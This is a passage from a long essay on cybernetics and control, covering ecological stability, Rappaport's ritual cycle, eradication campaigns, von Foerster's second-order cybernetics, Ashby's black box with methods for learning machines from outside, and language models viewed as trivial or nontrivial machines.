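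Cox also gives reasons not to turn this into a case against control. Nobody can manage anything without simplifying it, and protecting a single species can preserve the habitat it needs. Fishermen may empty the sea if nobody restrains them. Private companies and local communities also choose quick fixes and get stuck with them. Because Holling and Meffe's rule refers to "critical" variation, managers must still make the hardest judgment, which is deciding which variation matters before they remove it.

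### Does complexity keep a system steady?

In his 1968 paper, Bateson assumed that the interlocking loops of a forest or a society keep it steady. Many ecologists of the time agreed that a web with more species and more links should be more stable, because if one species becomes rare, others can take over its role. In 1970 Ashby and Mark Gardner tested the general idea on a computer by connecting the variables of small systems at random. As the number of connections increased, the probability that a system was stable fell abruptly.

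Robert May, an Australian physicist who had turned to ecology, generalized the result in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). May imagined a community near equilibrium in which each species, if left alone, would return at a rate of 1 after a small disturbance. There are three other quantities:

- $S$ is the number of species.
- $C$ is the chance that one species directly affects another.
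- $s$ is the typical strength of an effect, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

A large community of this kind is almost certainly stable if

$$s\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. The reason is roughly that each species receives pushes from about $SC$ others. Random pushes partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. When it exceeds 1, the pushes overwhelm each species' own tendency to return. With $s = 0.3$ and $C = 0.1$, a community of 100 species gives 0.95 and is stable. One of 120 gives 1.04 and is not.

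This result rules out the simple argument that nature is steady because it is complicated. But food webs are not random. In a predator-prey pair, one species gains what the other loses, which tends to damp disturbances. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, found that a web made only of such pairs could be stable up to a value of about 2.75. In the same example, that raises the limit from about 111 species to about 840.

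May's theorem narrows Bateson's argument. If most ways of connecting the parts of a large system are unstable, a system that has persisted probably has an unusual arrangement, and people who change it blindly are more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a system left alone to stay as it is. Holling adds that a community may persist even when its numbers fluctuate.

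Field evidence also weakened the idea of a balance of nature. Connell and Sousa (1983), in *On the Evidence Needed to Judge Ecological Stability or Persistence*, reviewed long records of animal and plant numbers and found little sign of one. They also found no good evidence that undisturbed natural communities have several stable states, which counts against Holling's view. Later work on shallow lakes, which can switch between clear and murky water, fits his view better. But Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 4,600 measured responses to environmental change and rarely detected a threshold. Sudden collapse is a danger in some systems, but perhaps not in ecosystems generally.

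The objection that nature has no balance is weaker against Bateson's theory of flexibility than against his earlier appeal to homeostasis. He defined a healthy civilization as one whose flexibility matches that of its environment, and he allowed even the civilization's basic features to change slowly. This definition doesn't assume a balance in nature.

### Regulation that nobody planned

If deliberate control uses up flexibility, customs that evolved without a plan might preserve it. Rappaport's *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968) is the best-known attempt to find such a case. It presents the pig festival of the Tsembaga, a Maring-speaking group of about 200, as one stage in a longer cycle of war and peace.

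After a war, the Tsembaga planted a sacred shrub and accepted a truce until they had raised enough pigs to repay the ancestors in full. Women did much of the work of feeding the pigs, and when the herd reached about 170, their complaints helped bring on the festival. The men then uprooted the shrub and, over the following year, gave much of the pork to their allies. After that they were free to fight. Rappaport argued that this cycle kept pigs, people and land in balance, limited the fighting, and delivered meat when people needed it.

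In 1973 Steven Shantzis and William Behrens built a computer model of this system. The ritual cycle kept the model population within what the land could feed. When they added modern medicine or removed warfare, the population outgrew the land and crashed. This closely resembles Bateson's story about well-meant intervention. However, the modelers had written Rappaport's assumptions into the program, so its behavior shows that his account is consistent but is little evidence that it is true. In the 1980s Theodore Foin and William Davis built their own models and questioned whether the Maring had been in equilibrium at all.

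The trigger is also flawed, because the women's complaints depended on how many pigs each of them had to feed. If the population doubled, twice as many women could feed twice as many pigs on the same land before anyone complained. The festival could therefore limit pigs per person but not people per hectare. To limit population density, the cycle would need wars or disease to kill more people as land grew scarce, which also makes it a poor model for planners.

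Rice growing in Bali provides better evidence. Farmers there shared water through a network of temples, whose meetings set the dates for planting and for leaving fields empty. If everyone planted at once, there would be too little water, but if they planted at different times, pests could move from one field to the next. Cox cites the anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who described how the old coordination broke down and pests multiplied when experts pressed farmers to plant new rice as often as possible. In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated 172 farmers' associations along two rivers and got high harvests when groups about the size of the temple networks coordinated their planting. Nobody had designed the whole network, but farmers deliberately planned their own part of it and could see the results within a season.

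### Smallpox

Bateson wrote that famines and epidemics were "the age-old correctives for population excess." In 1967, when smallpox was infecting more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to reduce cases to zero. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Few efforts to push a single variable to its limit have been as clear-cut or as beneficial.

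The campaign succeeded partly because the virus was an easy target. It lived only in people, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one vaccination gave years of protection. The teams also changed their method. The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population, but they learned that they could stop outbreaks with far fewer doses by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. They used each new case to decide where to go next.

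Nothing that people valued depended on the smallpox virus. Ending vaccination still had a side effect, because the vaccine also protected people against mpox, a related disease. Rimoin and colleagues (2010) found that in part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mpox had become about twenty times as common in the thirty years after vaccination ended. This is the kind of loop Bateson warned about, but its harm is very small compared with that of smallpox.

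The same organization had less success with malaria. In 1955 it launched an eradication campaign that relied heavily on spraying houses with DDT. Sri Lanka reduced malaria to 17 recorded cases in 1963 and stopped spraying, but by the end of the decade it had an epidemic of about half a million cases. People could carry the parasite without symptoms, and mosquitoes could spread it from them to others, so a low case count did not mean that the disease was nearly gone. The first campaign had stopped monitoring too early. Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria in 2012 with much more careful surveillance.

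### What makes control of one variable fail

Smallpox and the lamprey show that pushing one variable to an extreme does not by itself damage a system. The effect depends largely on what the variable did for the rest of the system. Light fires cleared fuel, and the cod left in the sea produced the next generation, but the smallpox virus had no comparable function. Volterra's orchard is like the fires and the cod because the spray killed predators that had been controlling the pests.

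Control is also more dangerous when the warning comes late. The imaginary fishery loses only 12 fish in its first ten years, and the trawlers' catch rates hid the decline of the real cod. A manager can compensate by leaving more room than seems necessary, but only if the estimate of that room is roughly right. Canada meant to leave some room but didn't, because its count of the cod was wrong.

An accurate warning is useless if people can't act on it. By 1989 the government knew that the cod estimates were wrong, but it kept the fishery open because towns depended on it. In Bateson's terms, the flexibility of the fish depended on the flexibility of the towns, a link that fisheries science alone would have missed. The towns needed other jobs before anyone could cut the quota in time.

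The northern cod fishery is now a test of his prediction that people expand into any room they create. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* gives quotas of 18,000 tonnes when the fishery reopened in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The latest increase came after Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) assessed the stock as being in its "Healthy Zone," with a 70 percent probability that it was above the zone's threshold. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* objects that the label changed mostly because the department revised its benchmarks and estimates, and that there are few additional cod in the sea. A scientist quoted by Forward says the boats take 5 to 7 percent of the stock, while the fishermen's union puts the figure at 12 percent in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).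 If the stock estimate is correct this time, either share is well below the roughly 20 percent that Canada aimed for in the 1980s.

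## Putting the observer into the system

The scientists who overestimated the northern cod took part of their evidence from the trawlers that were depleting it, so their evidence about the fish partly reflected the fleet. Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, criticized the more general habit of leaving the observer out of the description. His best-known statement of this criticism is a short evening address, von Foerster (1979), *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*.

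### The address

Von Foerster began with Humberto Maturana's proposition, "Anything said is said by an observer," and added the corollary that anything said is said *to* an observer. A description therefore needs someone to make it, a language to make it in and someone to hear it. He regarded two observers who share a language as the nucleus of a society, and compared observers, language and society to the chicken, the egg and the rooster, because none of the three can come first.

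Von Foerster then claimed that the central problems of the day were social and that Western habits of explanation made them hard even to notice. People explain things by causes and deductions, he said, and would rather not see what they can't explain. He compared this to the eye's blind spot. The retina has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, yet nobody sees a black patch there, so people do not see that they do not see. He called this a second-order deficiency and held that only a second-order therapy could overcome it.

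The history of the blind spot counts against that conclusion. The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered it in the 1660s by ordinary reasoning about causes. He knew from dissection that the optic nerve enters the eye off center, and he wondered what would happen to an image that fell on that spot. So he put two paper disks on a wall, closed one eye, stared at one disk and backed away until the other vanished. Von Foerster's other illustration was Don Juan, the Yaqui teacher in Carlos Castaneda's books, which most anthropologists now regard as fiction.

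Von Foerster then attacked objectivity, which he defined as the rule that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He called the rule nonsense, because an observer with no properties could not describe anything. He wanted people to ask what an observer's properties are. He did not recommend subjectivity, because he thought denying a nonsensical statement only produces another one.

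His example was obscenity. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting, so von Foerster mocked the Supreme Court for trying to list the properties of obscene objects. (The Court had in fact put observers into its test in 1957, when it asked how the average person would judge a work by the standards of the community.)

From this he drew the distinction that made the address famous, between first-order cybernetics (the cybernetics of observed systems) and second-order cybernetics (the cybernetics of observing systems).

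Von Foerster said that this agreed with a distinction Gordon Pask had published in 1969. The observer states the system's purpose in a first-order stipulation and his own purpose in a second-order one. An inspector who says that a school exists to raise exam results, and measures how well it does so, is making a first-order stipulation. It becomes second-order when the inspector also says what the inspection is for, such as deciding which schools to close. The teachers observe the school too, and can say what they are there to do, whatever the inspector has written.

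In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow left open who interprets behavior as purposeful. Pask answered that the observer does, and has a purpose in doing so.

Von Foerster concluded that the cybernetics of societies must be second-order, because if people don't state their own purposes, others will choose purposes for them, and they can then excuse themselves by saying they only obeyed orders. Bateson's Mr. Smith, who leaves most of what he cares about outside the boardroom, is close to this position. The conclusion is moral, and von Foerster had already proposed increasing the number of choices as a rule of conduct. Stating purposes doesn't settle disputes, though, since the inspector and the teachers may all state theirs honestly and still disagree about closing the school.

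### Mead's proposal and the dates

Histories such as *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004) usually date the distinction to 1974, but reprints of the address are dated 1979. Von Foerster used the title *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* twice. He first gave it to a compilation published in 1974, which defines the two kinds of cybernetics but does not develop the idea further, according to *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns* (Krippendorff, 2008). The address appeared in 1979 in a book edited by Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who had studied with Ashby. *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (Krippendorff and Pooley, 2023) traces that book to a conference Krippendorff organized in 1974. Two of the address's notes cite works from 1975, so von Foerster probably spoke at the conference and finished the notes later.

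The phrase came from Margaret Mead's 1967 talk to the American Society for Cybernetics in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which Krippendorff attended. In the interview with Pooley, he remembered people shouting and at least one walking out, because they had heard that the CIA helped fund cybernetics and the Vietnam War was on. Mead said that the early Macy meetings had excited her so much that she lost a tooth without noticing. She also warned that computers were entering trade and the Cold War while nobody understood what they did there, and she wanted cyberneticians to study their own practices. Krippendorff was stunned but admitted that he did not fully grasp the implications until later.

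In an extract from the printed talk, republished by the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), Mead asks surprisingly practical questions about the new society. She asks how many members it wanted, which groups it should not recruit from, how it could keep its membership from ageing until young people no longer wanted to join, and whether it should set a date to disband. She had reason to ask, because she had hoped in the 1940s that cybernetics would give the sciences a common language and had watched it fragment instead.

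Mead's proposal was more modest than von Foerster's. A society can examine its membership, its money and its effects on the world without taking a position on objectivity.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster founded the laboratory in 1958, in the university's department of electrical engineering. Ashby, Pask, Maturana and Varela all spent time there. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* describes the machines the laboratory's engineers built. Murray Babcock's Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton was a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger the more signals they carried. One such network could "observe" another and alter its behavior. Another machine, the Numarete, counted all the objects in front of it at once and displayed the number on a panel. Its circuits filtered out every property of the objects except their number.

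Babcock's automaton had no obvious practical use, and the laboratory depended on outside funding. Hutchinson, in *"Nerve Center" of the Cybernetic World*, counts 25 grants between 1958 and 1975. The Navy suddenly withdrew its support in 1963. The Air Force continued its support, largely because two civilian officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, liked to fund unusual research. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, dates the decline from 1970, when Wooster and Swanson had lost their posts and the Air Force had dissolved their directorate.

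Congress made things worse when it passed Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the 1970 defense budget, which required that research paid for by the military relate directly to a military function. Mansfield objected to universities' dependence on the military. Physics Today reported his figure of $400 million a year for defense research that served no particular mission. Officials replied that much of that work bore on current or potential military needs. Bateson might have used the amendment as an example of conscious purpose because, as Müller notes, it grew out of opposition to the Vietnam War but took money from basic research and left weapons research alone.

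Von Foerster's letters from these years are sad to read. In July 1970 he was in Washington nearly every other week looking for a new sponsor. In February 1972 he and his colleagues asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 to build a computer system that would help citizens solve social problems. By that summer the laboratory had one employee, whom von Foerster paid himself. In May 1973 he learned that the only government office that had not yet refused him did not intend to help. A month later he asked a foundation in San Francisco for $16,000 for a project called "Cybernetics of Cybernetics," and in 1974 he retired.

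Von Foerster tended to blame himself for the laboratory's closure, but Müller attributes it to lack of money alone. Stuart Umpleby, a graduate of the laboratory, instead recalls in Illinois ECE's *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory* that scientists of the 1970s strongly resisted including the observer in science. Both may be right, but the military money ran out before von Foerster had named second-order cybernetics, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the idea was any good.

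### Square roots and objects

Von Foerster used eigenvalues to explain why observers would find the world full of stable objects, and mostly agree on them, if they know it only through their own nervous systems. He used the word for a value that an operation settles on when someone keeps applying it to its own results. His example was taking square roots repeatedly. This use is looser than the ordinary mathematical one, in which an eigenvalue is the factor by which an operation stretches certain vectors.

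| Square roots taken | Starting from 100 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.162 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 1.778 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 1.334 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 1.155 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 1.075 | 0.931 |

After $n$ square roots, a positive starting number $x$ has become $x^{1/2^n}$. The exponent approaches zero, and any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so the result approaches 1 whatever the starting number. We can't infer the operation from this limit either, because repeated cube roots also approach 1, and so does repeatedly averaging the number with 1.

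Von Foerster thought that people come to know objects in much the same way. A baby reaches for a ball, sees and feels what happens, and reaches again, until its movements and sensations settle into a steady pattern. "Ball" is a name for that pattern. The pattern alone, like the number 1, does not show what produced it.

This is an attractive account of agreement, because observers who start from very different places can end up with the same value. But the operation determines that value, and when a baby reaches for a ball, the ball is part of the operation. If a parent swaps the ball for a brick, the same reaching settles into a different pattern.

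The operation is also easier to discover than the example implies. It can't be identified from the final 1 alone, but an observer can put in 100 and check the result after one step. A square root gives 10, a cube root gives 4.64 and averaging with 1 gives 50.5. More generally, an experimenter can often identify the operation of a settled system by disturbing it.

### From "said by" to "depends on"

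Maturana's proposition is true, and von Foerster readily acknowledged that it was close to a tautology, but it is not a good argument against objectivity. Every description needs an observer, but it doesn't follow that what is described depends on the observer, just as a mountain doesn't depend on the camera that photographs it. The philosopher David Stove nominated a similar inference, from "we can know things only as they relate to us" to "we cannot know things as they are in themselves," as the worst argument in the world.

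The laboratory's own Numarete illustrates the mistake. Its designers chose to have it count objects rather than detect their color or weight, so its description reflected its construction. But the number it displayed also depended on how many objects were in front of it.

*Von Foerster's ideas* (Berrisford, 2017), a self-published critique, makes a similar point about people. Anyone can apply Newton's laws of motion without knowing anything about Newton, and spectators can follow a tennis scoreboard without knowing the umpire. They need to know the language of the description, but they can check the description without a theory of the person who wrote it.

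Working scientists had also abandoned von Foerster's definition of objectivity long before. In the early 1820s the astronomer Friedrich Bessel found that he and a colleague differed by about a second when they timed the same stars crossing a wire in the telescope. Astronomers began to measure each observer's habitual error, which they called the personal equation, and to correct for it. They included the observer's properties in the calculation to get a result that did not depend on who was looking.

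Defenders of second-order cybernetics have replies to this. Glanville observes that an experimenter in optics doesn't simply put down a lens, a screen and a lamp, but moves them about until the desired image appears, and then leaves the moving out of the report. That is often true. But suppose one student gets a sharp image with the lamp 30 centimeters from the lens and the screen 15 centimeters away, while another gets one with both at 20. The formula for a thin lens gives

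$$\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{15} = \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{10},$$

so both students find a focal length of 10 centimeters. Their choices affected the setup and left the lens as it was.

Glanville also compares first-order cybernetics to Newton's physics and second-order cybernetics to Einstein's, which includes the observer. The comparison supports the opposing view at least as well. In relativity, measured times and lengths depend on the observer's motion, but there are exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and all observers agree on the speed of light.

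For Glanville, first-order cybernetics is a limiting case in which the link from the observed system back to the observer is weak enough to ignore. This turns a doctrine about all knowledge into a question people can investigate case by case. An astronomer has almost no effect on a star, a pollster may have some effect on an election, and a central banker who predicts a bank run may well cause one.

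### When the controller's own acts count

Berrisford grants that observers can affect the social systems they describe. But they do so mostly by acting, and Krippendorff complains that second-order cybernetics has paid too little attention to action. Living things did not change when Maturana and Varela began to call them autopoietic. Krippendorff prefers to speak of participants, and considers Ashby's work of the 1950s a better model. Ashby treated the experimenter and the object as one larger system, in which the experimenter sees only the consequences of his own acts. Ashby's models therefore included both the changes he introduced and the changes that followed.

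A controller's model must include the effects of the controller's own acts whenever those effects are large enough to matter. The objection about objectivity does not defeat this part of the argument, because one can accept it and still believe in an independent world.

Engineers had already accepted that a controller must account for the effects of its own actions. In the 1976 conversation with Brand and Mead, Bateson described an automatic pilot that steers a ship east by turning the rudder in proportion to the error. The ship is heavy and keeps swinging after it reaches the right heading, so it yaws back and forth across the Atlantic. A second device corrects this by measuring how fast the ship is turning and easing the rudder accordingly. With this added measurement, the pilot can allow for the continuing effect of its last correction without a theory of the observer.

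Public forecasts are a harder case, because people hear them and respond. Imagine that 960 cars would cross a bridge in the morning rush if nobody predicted anything, and that every two cars in a broadcast forecast persuade one driver to stay away. If the station announces $F$ cars, the number that come is

$$960 - 0.5F.$$

The station starts with a forecast of 960, which is correct for a bridge without forecasts, and afterward simply announces the previous day's count.

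| Day | Forecast | Cars that come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 480 |
| 2 | 480 | 720 |
| 3 | 720 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 660 |
| 5 | 660 | 630 |

The forecasts converge on 640, the only figure that comes true when the station announces it. This makes 640 an eigenvalue in von Foerster's sense. A forecaster who knew how drivers respond could announce it on the first day. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and the public's response has no sudden jumps. It may still be hard to find. If each additional car in the forecast kept more than one driver away, a station that announced the previous day's count as its forecast would miss by more every day, like the bather who turns the tap too far.

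The example also separates observing from acting. A forecaster who writes 960 in a notebook and tells nobody will be exactly right, because the prediction changes the traffic only when the station broadcasts it.

Hurricane Rita showed the difference on a large scale. In September 2005, three weeks after Katrina flooded New Orleans, forecasters warned that Rita might strike near Houston. The warnings had no effect on the storm, which turned east and spared the city the worst, but they led more than two million people to leave. Many came from areas that nobody had told to evacuate, and they sat in traffic for a day or more in great heat. The evacuation caused most of the deaths in Texas. A model of the storm could leave out the forecasters, but a plan for the roads had to include how people would respond to the forecast.

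Twelve years later, as Hurricane Harvey approached, Houston's mayor decided against ordering an evacuation, citing what had happened during Rita. Floods then killed dozens of people in the area, and people still dispute whether he was right. His forecast had included the effects his own order would have, but he still had to guess their size.

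## Ashby's box and machines with a history

W. Ross Ashby once gave an aluminum box with two switches and two lamps to the graduate students who wanted to work with him. He told them to find out how it worked and said he would be back in the morning. Heinz von Foerster, who kept late hours at the Biological Computer Laboratory, saw them drawing up tables and told them to forget it. They said they almost had it. At six in the morning they were still sitting there, "pale and green." Ashby then told them there were $10^{126}$ possibilities, and they relaxed.

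In *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) used the story to argue that nobody can work out even a simple machine from the outside if its past changes its behavior. Working out a brain or a society would then be hopeless. If he was right, the case against deliberate control is much stronger, because people can't reliably steer a system they can't predict. But the number of machines a box might contain is a poor guide to how long it takes to find the right one.

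### Inputs, outputs and a hidden state

Von Foerster set out the distinction in a 1970 essay on learning and memory. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a nontrivial machine also depends on an internal state that its past inputs have changed. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $z$ the internal state, then

$$y = f(x, z), \qquad z' = g(x, z),$$

where $z'$ is the state at the next step. The machine is trivial if $z$ never changes or makes no difference to the output.

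A ceiling fan with a pull chain is a nontrivial machine. The first pull makes it turn slowly, the second and third each make it turn faster, and the fourth stops it. Every pull is the same input, but its effect depends on the pulls before it. Someone new to the fan can usually work out the pattern after about five pulls.

Neither kind of machine involves chance. *Anecdotes* (2013), a blog post, reprints a letter in which Stuart Umpleby asks who would want a car that turns left only 95 percent of the time when the driver turns the wheel left. Such a car would be random rather than nontrivial. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, identifies von Foerster's nontrivial machine with a kind of switching circuit that the engineer George Mealy described in 1955. Engineers use such circuits in elevators and traffic lights because they want the machine's response to depend on its past.

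Nizami also quotes a two-state example of von Foerster's that is easy to run by hand. This is a slightly simplified version.

| Input | Output in state I | Output in state II | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | None |
| S | 1 | 0 | Switches to the other state |
| A | 0 | 1 | None |

If someone types USA, the machine returns 111 when it starts in state I and 000 when it starts in state II. Von Foerster joked that the machine had different political persuasions. From state I, U gives 1, S gives 1 and switches the machine to state II, and A then gives 1. From state II, U gives 0, S gives 0 and switches the machine to state I, and A then gives 0.

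In this example, U gives 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its output shows which state the machine was in. Typing U after another letter shows which state that letter led to. Anyone who knows that the machine has at most two states can fill in the whole table by typing the eleven letters UUAUSUUAUSU.

The 1970 essay also shows how a hidden state can look like chance. An imaginary animal in a Y-shaped maze has eight internal states. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and gets a shock, which moves it up one state. In states 5 to 8 it turns right and finds food, which leaves its state alone. If all eight starting states are equally likely, the probability of a right turn rises from 1/2 on the first trial to 5/8, 3/4, 7/8 and finally 1. A statistician would see a gradual learning curve, although each animal follows a fixed rule and changes from left to right all at once. By the end the animal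 is a trivial machine, and von Foerster wondered what experimenters expected to learn about memory by opening it then. (He thought schools did much the same to children.)

### Von Foerster's arithmetic

Von Foerster described Ashby's box as having four inputs and four outputs, because its two switches have four on-off patterns and so do its two lamps. A trivial machine of this size assigns one of four outputs to each of four inputs, which can be done in $4^4 = 256$ ways. A nontrivial machine with $z$ states has one such assignment for each state, which gives $4^{4z}$ possibilities.

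| Four inputs and four outputs | Von Foerster's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial machines | 256 | $4^4 = 256$ |
| Nontrivial, 24 states | $6.3 \times 10^{57}$ | $4^{96} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{57}$ |
| Nontrivial, 256 states | about $10^{620}$ | $4^{1024} \approx 3 \times 10^{616}$ |
| Ashby's box, 4 states | $10^{126}$, quoting Ashby | $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

The third figure is too large by a factor of about 3,000, which hardly matters for his argument. The last figure is a bigger problem. A box with four inputs and four states has 16 combinations of input and state. Each combination allows four possible outputs and four possible next states. That makes $16^{16} = 2^{64}$ possible machines, so either the number or the description of the box is wrong.

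Von Foerster's formula also leaves out the rules for changing state, and he capped the number of useful states at 256. He reasoned that any further state would give the same output for every input as an existing one and so would be redundant. This is a mistake, because two such states can lead to different outputs later. Suppose a button lights a lamp on every third press. In any state, a press either lights the lamp or leaves it dark, so von Foerster's cap would be two states. The machine needs three, because the next press leaves the lamp dark both after no presses and after one, but the press after that lights the lamp only in the second case.

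The English version of his lecture also mistakenly lists "analytically determinable" as a property of both trivial and nontrivial machines. His argument requires nontrivial machines to be analytically indeterminable.

Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *The Ashby Box*, work backward from the figure of $10^{126}$ and find that a machine of this kind would need about 52 internal states, since $256^{52} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{125}$. Old telephone exchanges used a rotary switch with exactly 52 positions, and Ashby had used similar switches in an earlier machine. Fischer and Cretu built one remake with a 52-position switch and another with a 26-position switch, and found both generally indistinguishable from the original in use. They deliberately did not compare the insides, so the resemblance suggests but does not settle how Ashby built his. Xu and Bacon (2025), in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object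 within Context*, discuss a later hand-held version, which Fischer designed with Hengjie Li because few people have access to the original.

### Counting questions instead of machines

Von Foerster imagined checking the $6.3 \times 10^{57}$ machines at a rate of one per microsecond, and said that all the time since the world began would not be enough. That is true, but checking them individually is a very inefficient way to search, because a single trial can rule out many candidates at once. He didn't search that way himself for trivial machines. In the same lecture he considered a machine that replaces each of four letters with another, counted 24 ways of doing so, and said that four trials would reveal which one it was.

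The same holds for Ashby's box. Each answer is one of four lamp patterns, so it carries up to two bits and can cut the possibilities to a quarter. Telling $2^{64}$ machines apart takes at least 32 answers, because $4^{32} = 2^{64}$. Slightly fewer would do, since renaming the hidden states makes no visible difference. Even $10^{126}$ possibilities require only 210 answers. Students who flipped a switch every ten seconds for ten hours would have collected 3,600.

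These are minimums, and an answer carries two bits only if all four patterns are equally likely beforehand. Fischer and Cretu's remake gives a better idea of the work involved. They calculate that predicting it fully takes almost 422 bits, 416 for the wiring and 5.7 for the rotor's position, and conclude that without this knowledge it stays "forever enigmatic." But 422 bits is about what a computer uses to store a sentence of 53 characters, and an observer can collect that much quickly.

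In the 52-position remake, each flip of a switch moves the rotor one step, and the rotor returns to its starting position after 52 flips. Flipping one switch at a time produces only two of the four switch patterns at each position, because each flip changes whether the number of "on" switches is odd or even, and 52 is even. Two rounds are therefore enough to cover these patterns, if both switches are set the opposite way at each position in the second round. The 104 flips take about nine minutes at one every five seconds. Flipping both switches together reaches the rest of the wiring and takes about as long again. A person who doesn't know about the rotor needs longer, mainly to notice that the outputs repeat.

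People find such boxes hard. Umpleby's letter describes Ashby spending many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out the box he had built. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that knowing cybernetics helps little without a method for choosing the next flip.

### Methods for learning a machine from outside

The American mathematician Edward Moore had studied the problem before the 1970 essay, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Moore's experimenter can press buttons and watch outputs but can't look inside the machine. Moore proved that a finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states it could have and the machine can always return to any state it has left, but his method could take astronomically long.

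Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, found a much faster method in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The learner never observes a state directly. It compares histories (sequences of past inputs) by what happens after them, and treats two histories as leading to the same state until a test distinguishes them.

The button that lights a lamp on every third press shows how this works. The next press leaves the lamp dark after no presses or one press, but lights it after two, so the learner at first has two states. A test of two more presses separates the first two histories, because it ends in darkness after no presses and in light after one. The learner now has three states. After three presses, every test gives the same results as after none, so the table is complete.

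Angluin's learner tests what the machine does after a chosen sequence of inputs, and occasionally has a teacher check its finished table. If the table is wrong, the teacher supplies a sequence on which it fails. Angluin proved that the total number of tests and checks grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest sequence the teacher supplies. For a machine with four inputs and four states, and a teacher who supplies sequences of up to four inputs, the total is a few hundred.

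Ashby's students had no such teacher. They also couldn't reset the box to its starting state, as Angluin's method requires. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed the need for a reset in 1993. The teacher is harder to replace. Engineers usually substitute many test sequences, which catch common errors but can miss rare ones.

Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used the approach on real programs that set up secure internet connections, in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations* (2015). They sent messages in many different orders, built a table of states from the replies, and looked for paths that should not have existed. They found new security flaws in three widely used programs. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes an algorithm for learning and controlling boxes of Ashby's type.

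### Where the outside view fails

A tester cannot always work out how a machine behaves by trying inputs. Suppose a box with four inputs behaves in one fixed way until someone enters a particular sequence of 20 inputs, which changes its behavior. There are $4^{20}$ such sequences, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. A tester who enters one input a second may need about 35,000 years to find the right one. A computer that enters a million a second needs at most 13 days. If the sequence has 40 inputs, the same computer may need 38 billion years.

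This machine needs only 21 states to track how much of the sequence it has received and whether the change has happened. It is hard to identify because nearly every answer is the one the tester expected, and an expected answer carries almost no information. Moore had already described machines of this kind. They support von Foerster's conclusion to some extent, but for a reason that has little to do with the number of possible machines.

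Moore also proved that if nobody knows a limit on the number of states, no experiment can identify the machine, because some other machine would always have produced the same outputs so far and would differ later. Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, similarly argues that an observer may have a model that predicts a nontrivial machine well but can never be certain that the machine's behavior won't change.

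That is also true of machines that seem trivial. A light switch that has worked ten thousand times might contain a counter that disables it at the next press. Nobody can prove from outside that a machine is trivial, so this uncertainty can't distinguish nontrivial machines from trivial ones. People accept it for light switches and elevators, and can accept it for other machines when a mistake would do little harm.

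Prediction is also different from control. In 1954 Ashby built an earlier box with four switches, four lamps and a board for rewiring it, and tried to produce outputs he had chosen beforehand. Fischer and Cretu report that his control over the outputs was often limited and sometimes impossible. Similarly, if the two-state machine's S key breaks, an operator who knows the table perfectly still can't move the machine out of state I. This is a better argument for humility than the number of possible machines, because an operator who gained more knowledge would learn only that the goal is out of reach.

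### Opening a language model

The ban on looking inside has a wartime background. Warren McCulloch recalled a meeting at Princeton in January 1945 that considered two imaginary devices captured from the Germans, the first of which had exploded when someone opened it. Ricardo Uribe, who later kept Ashby's box, let nobody else open it and opened it himself only when it needed "a drop of oil." Moore compared an experimenter who obeys the ban to a psychiatrist, and one who looks inside to a brain surgeon.

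Language models are a useful test of how much the ban matters, because researchers can both question them and open them. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. If its learned numbers, called weights, and the random choices among likely words are fixed, the same text always gets the same continuation. The model is therefore a trivial machine if we count the whole context as its input, meaning the instructions, the conversation so far and the newest message. If we count only the newest message as its input, the model is nontrivial, and the rest of the context is its internal state. For example, the result of the message "make it shorter" depends on which text the conversation contains.

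The person describing the machine chooses between these descriptions. Any deterministic machine with a known starting state becomes trivial if its whole history is treated as one input. That doesn't make it predictable, because with 100,000 possible word pieces there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 pieces, and nobody can fill in a table that lists the output for each one. Von Foerster could treat trivial and predictable as nearly the same because his trivial machines had so few inputs.

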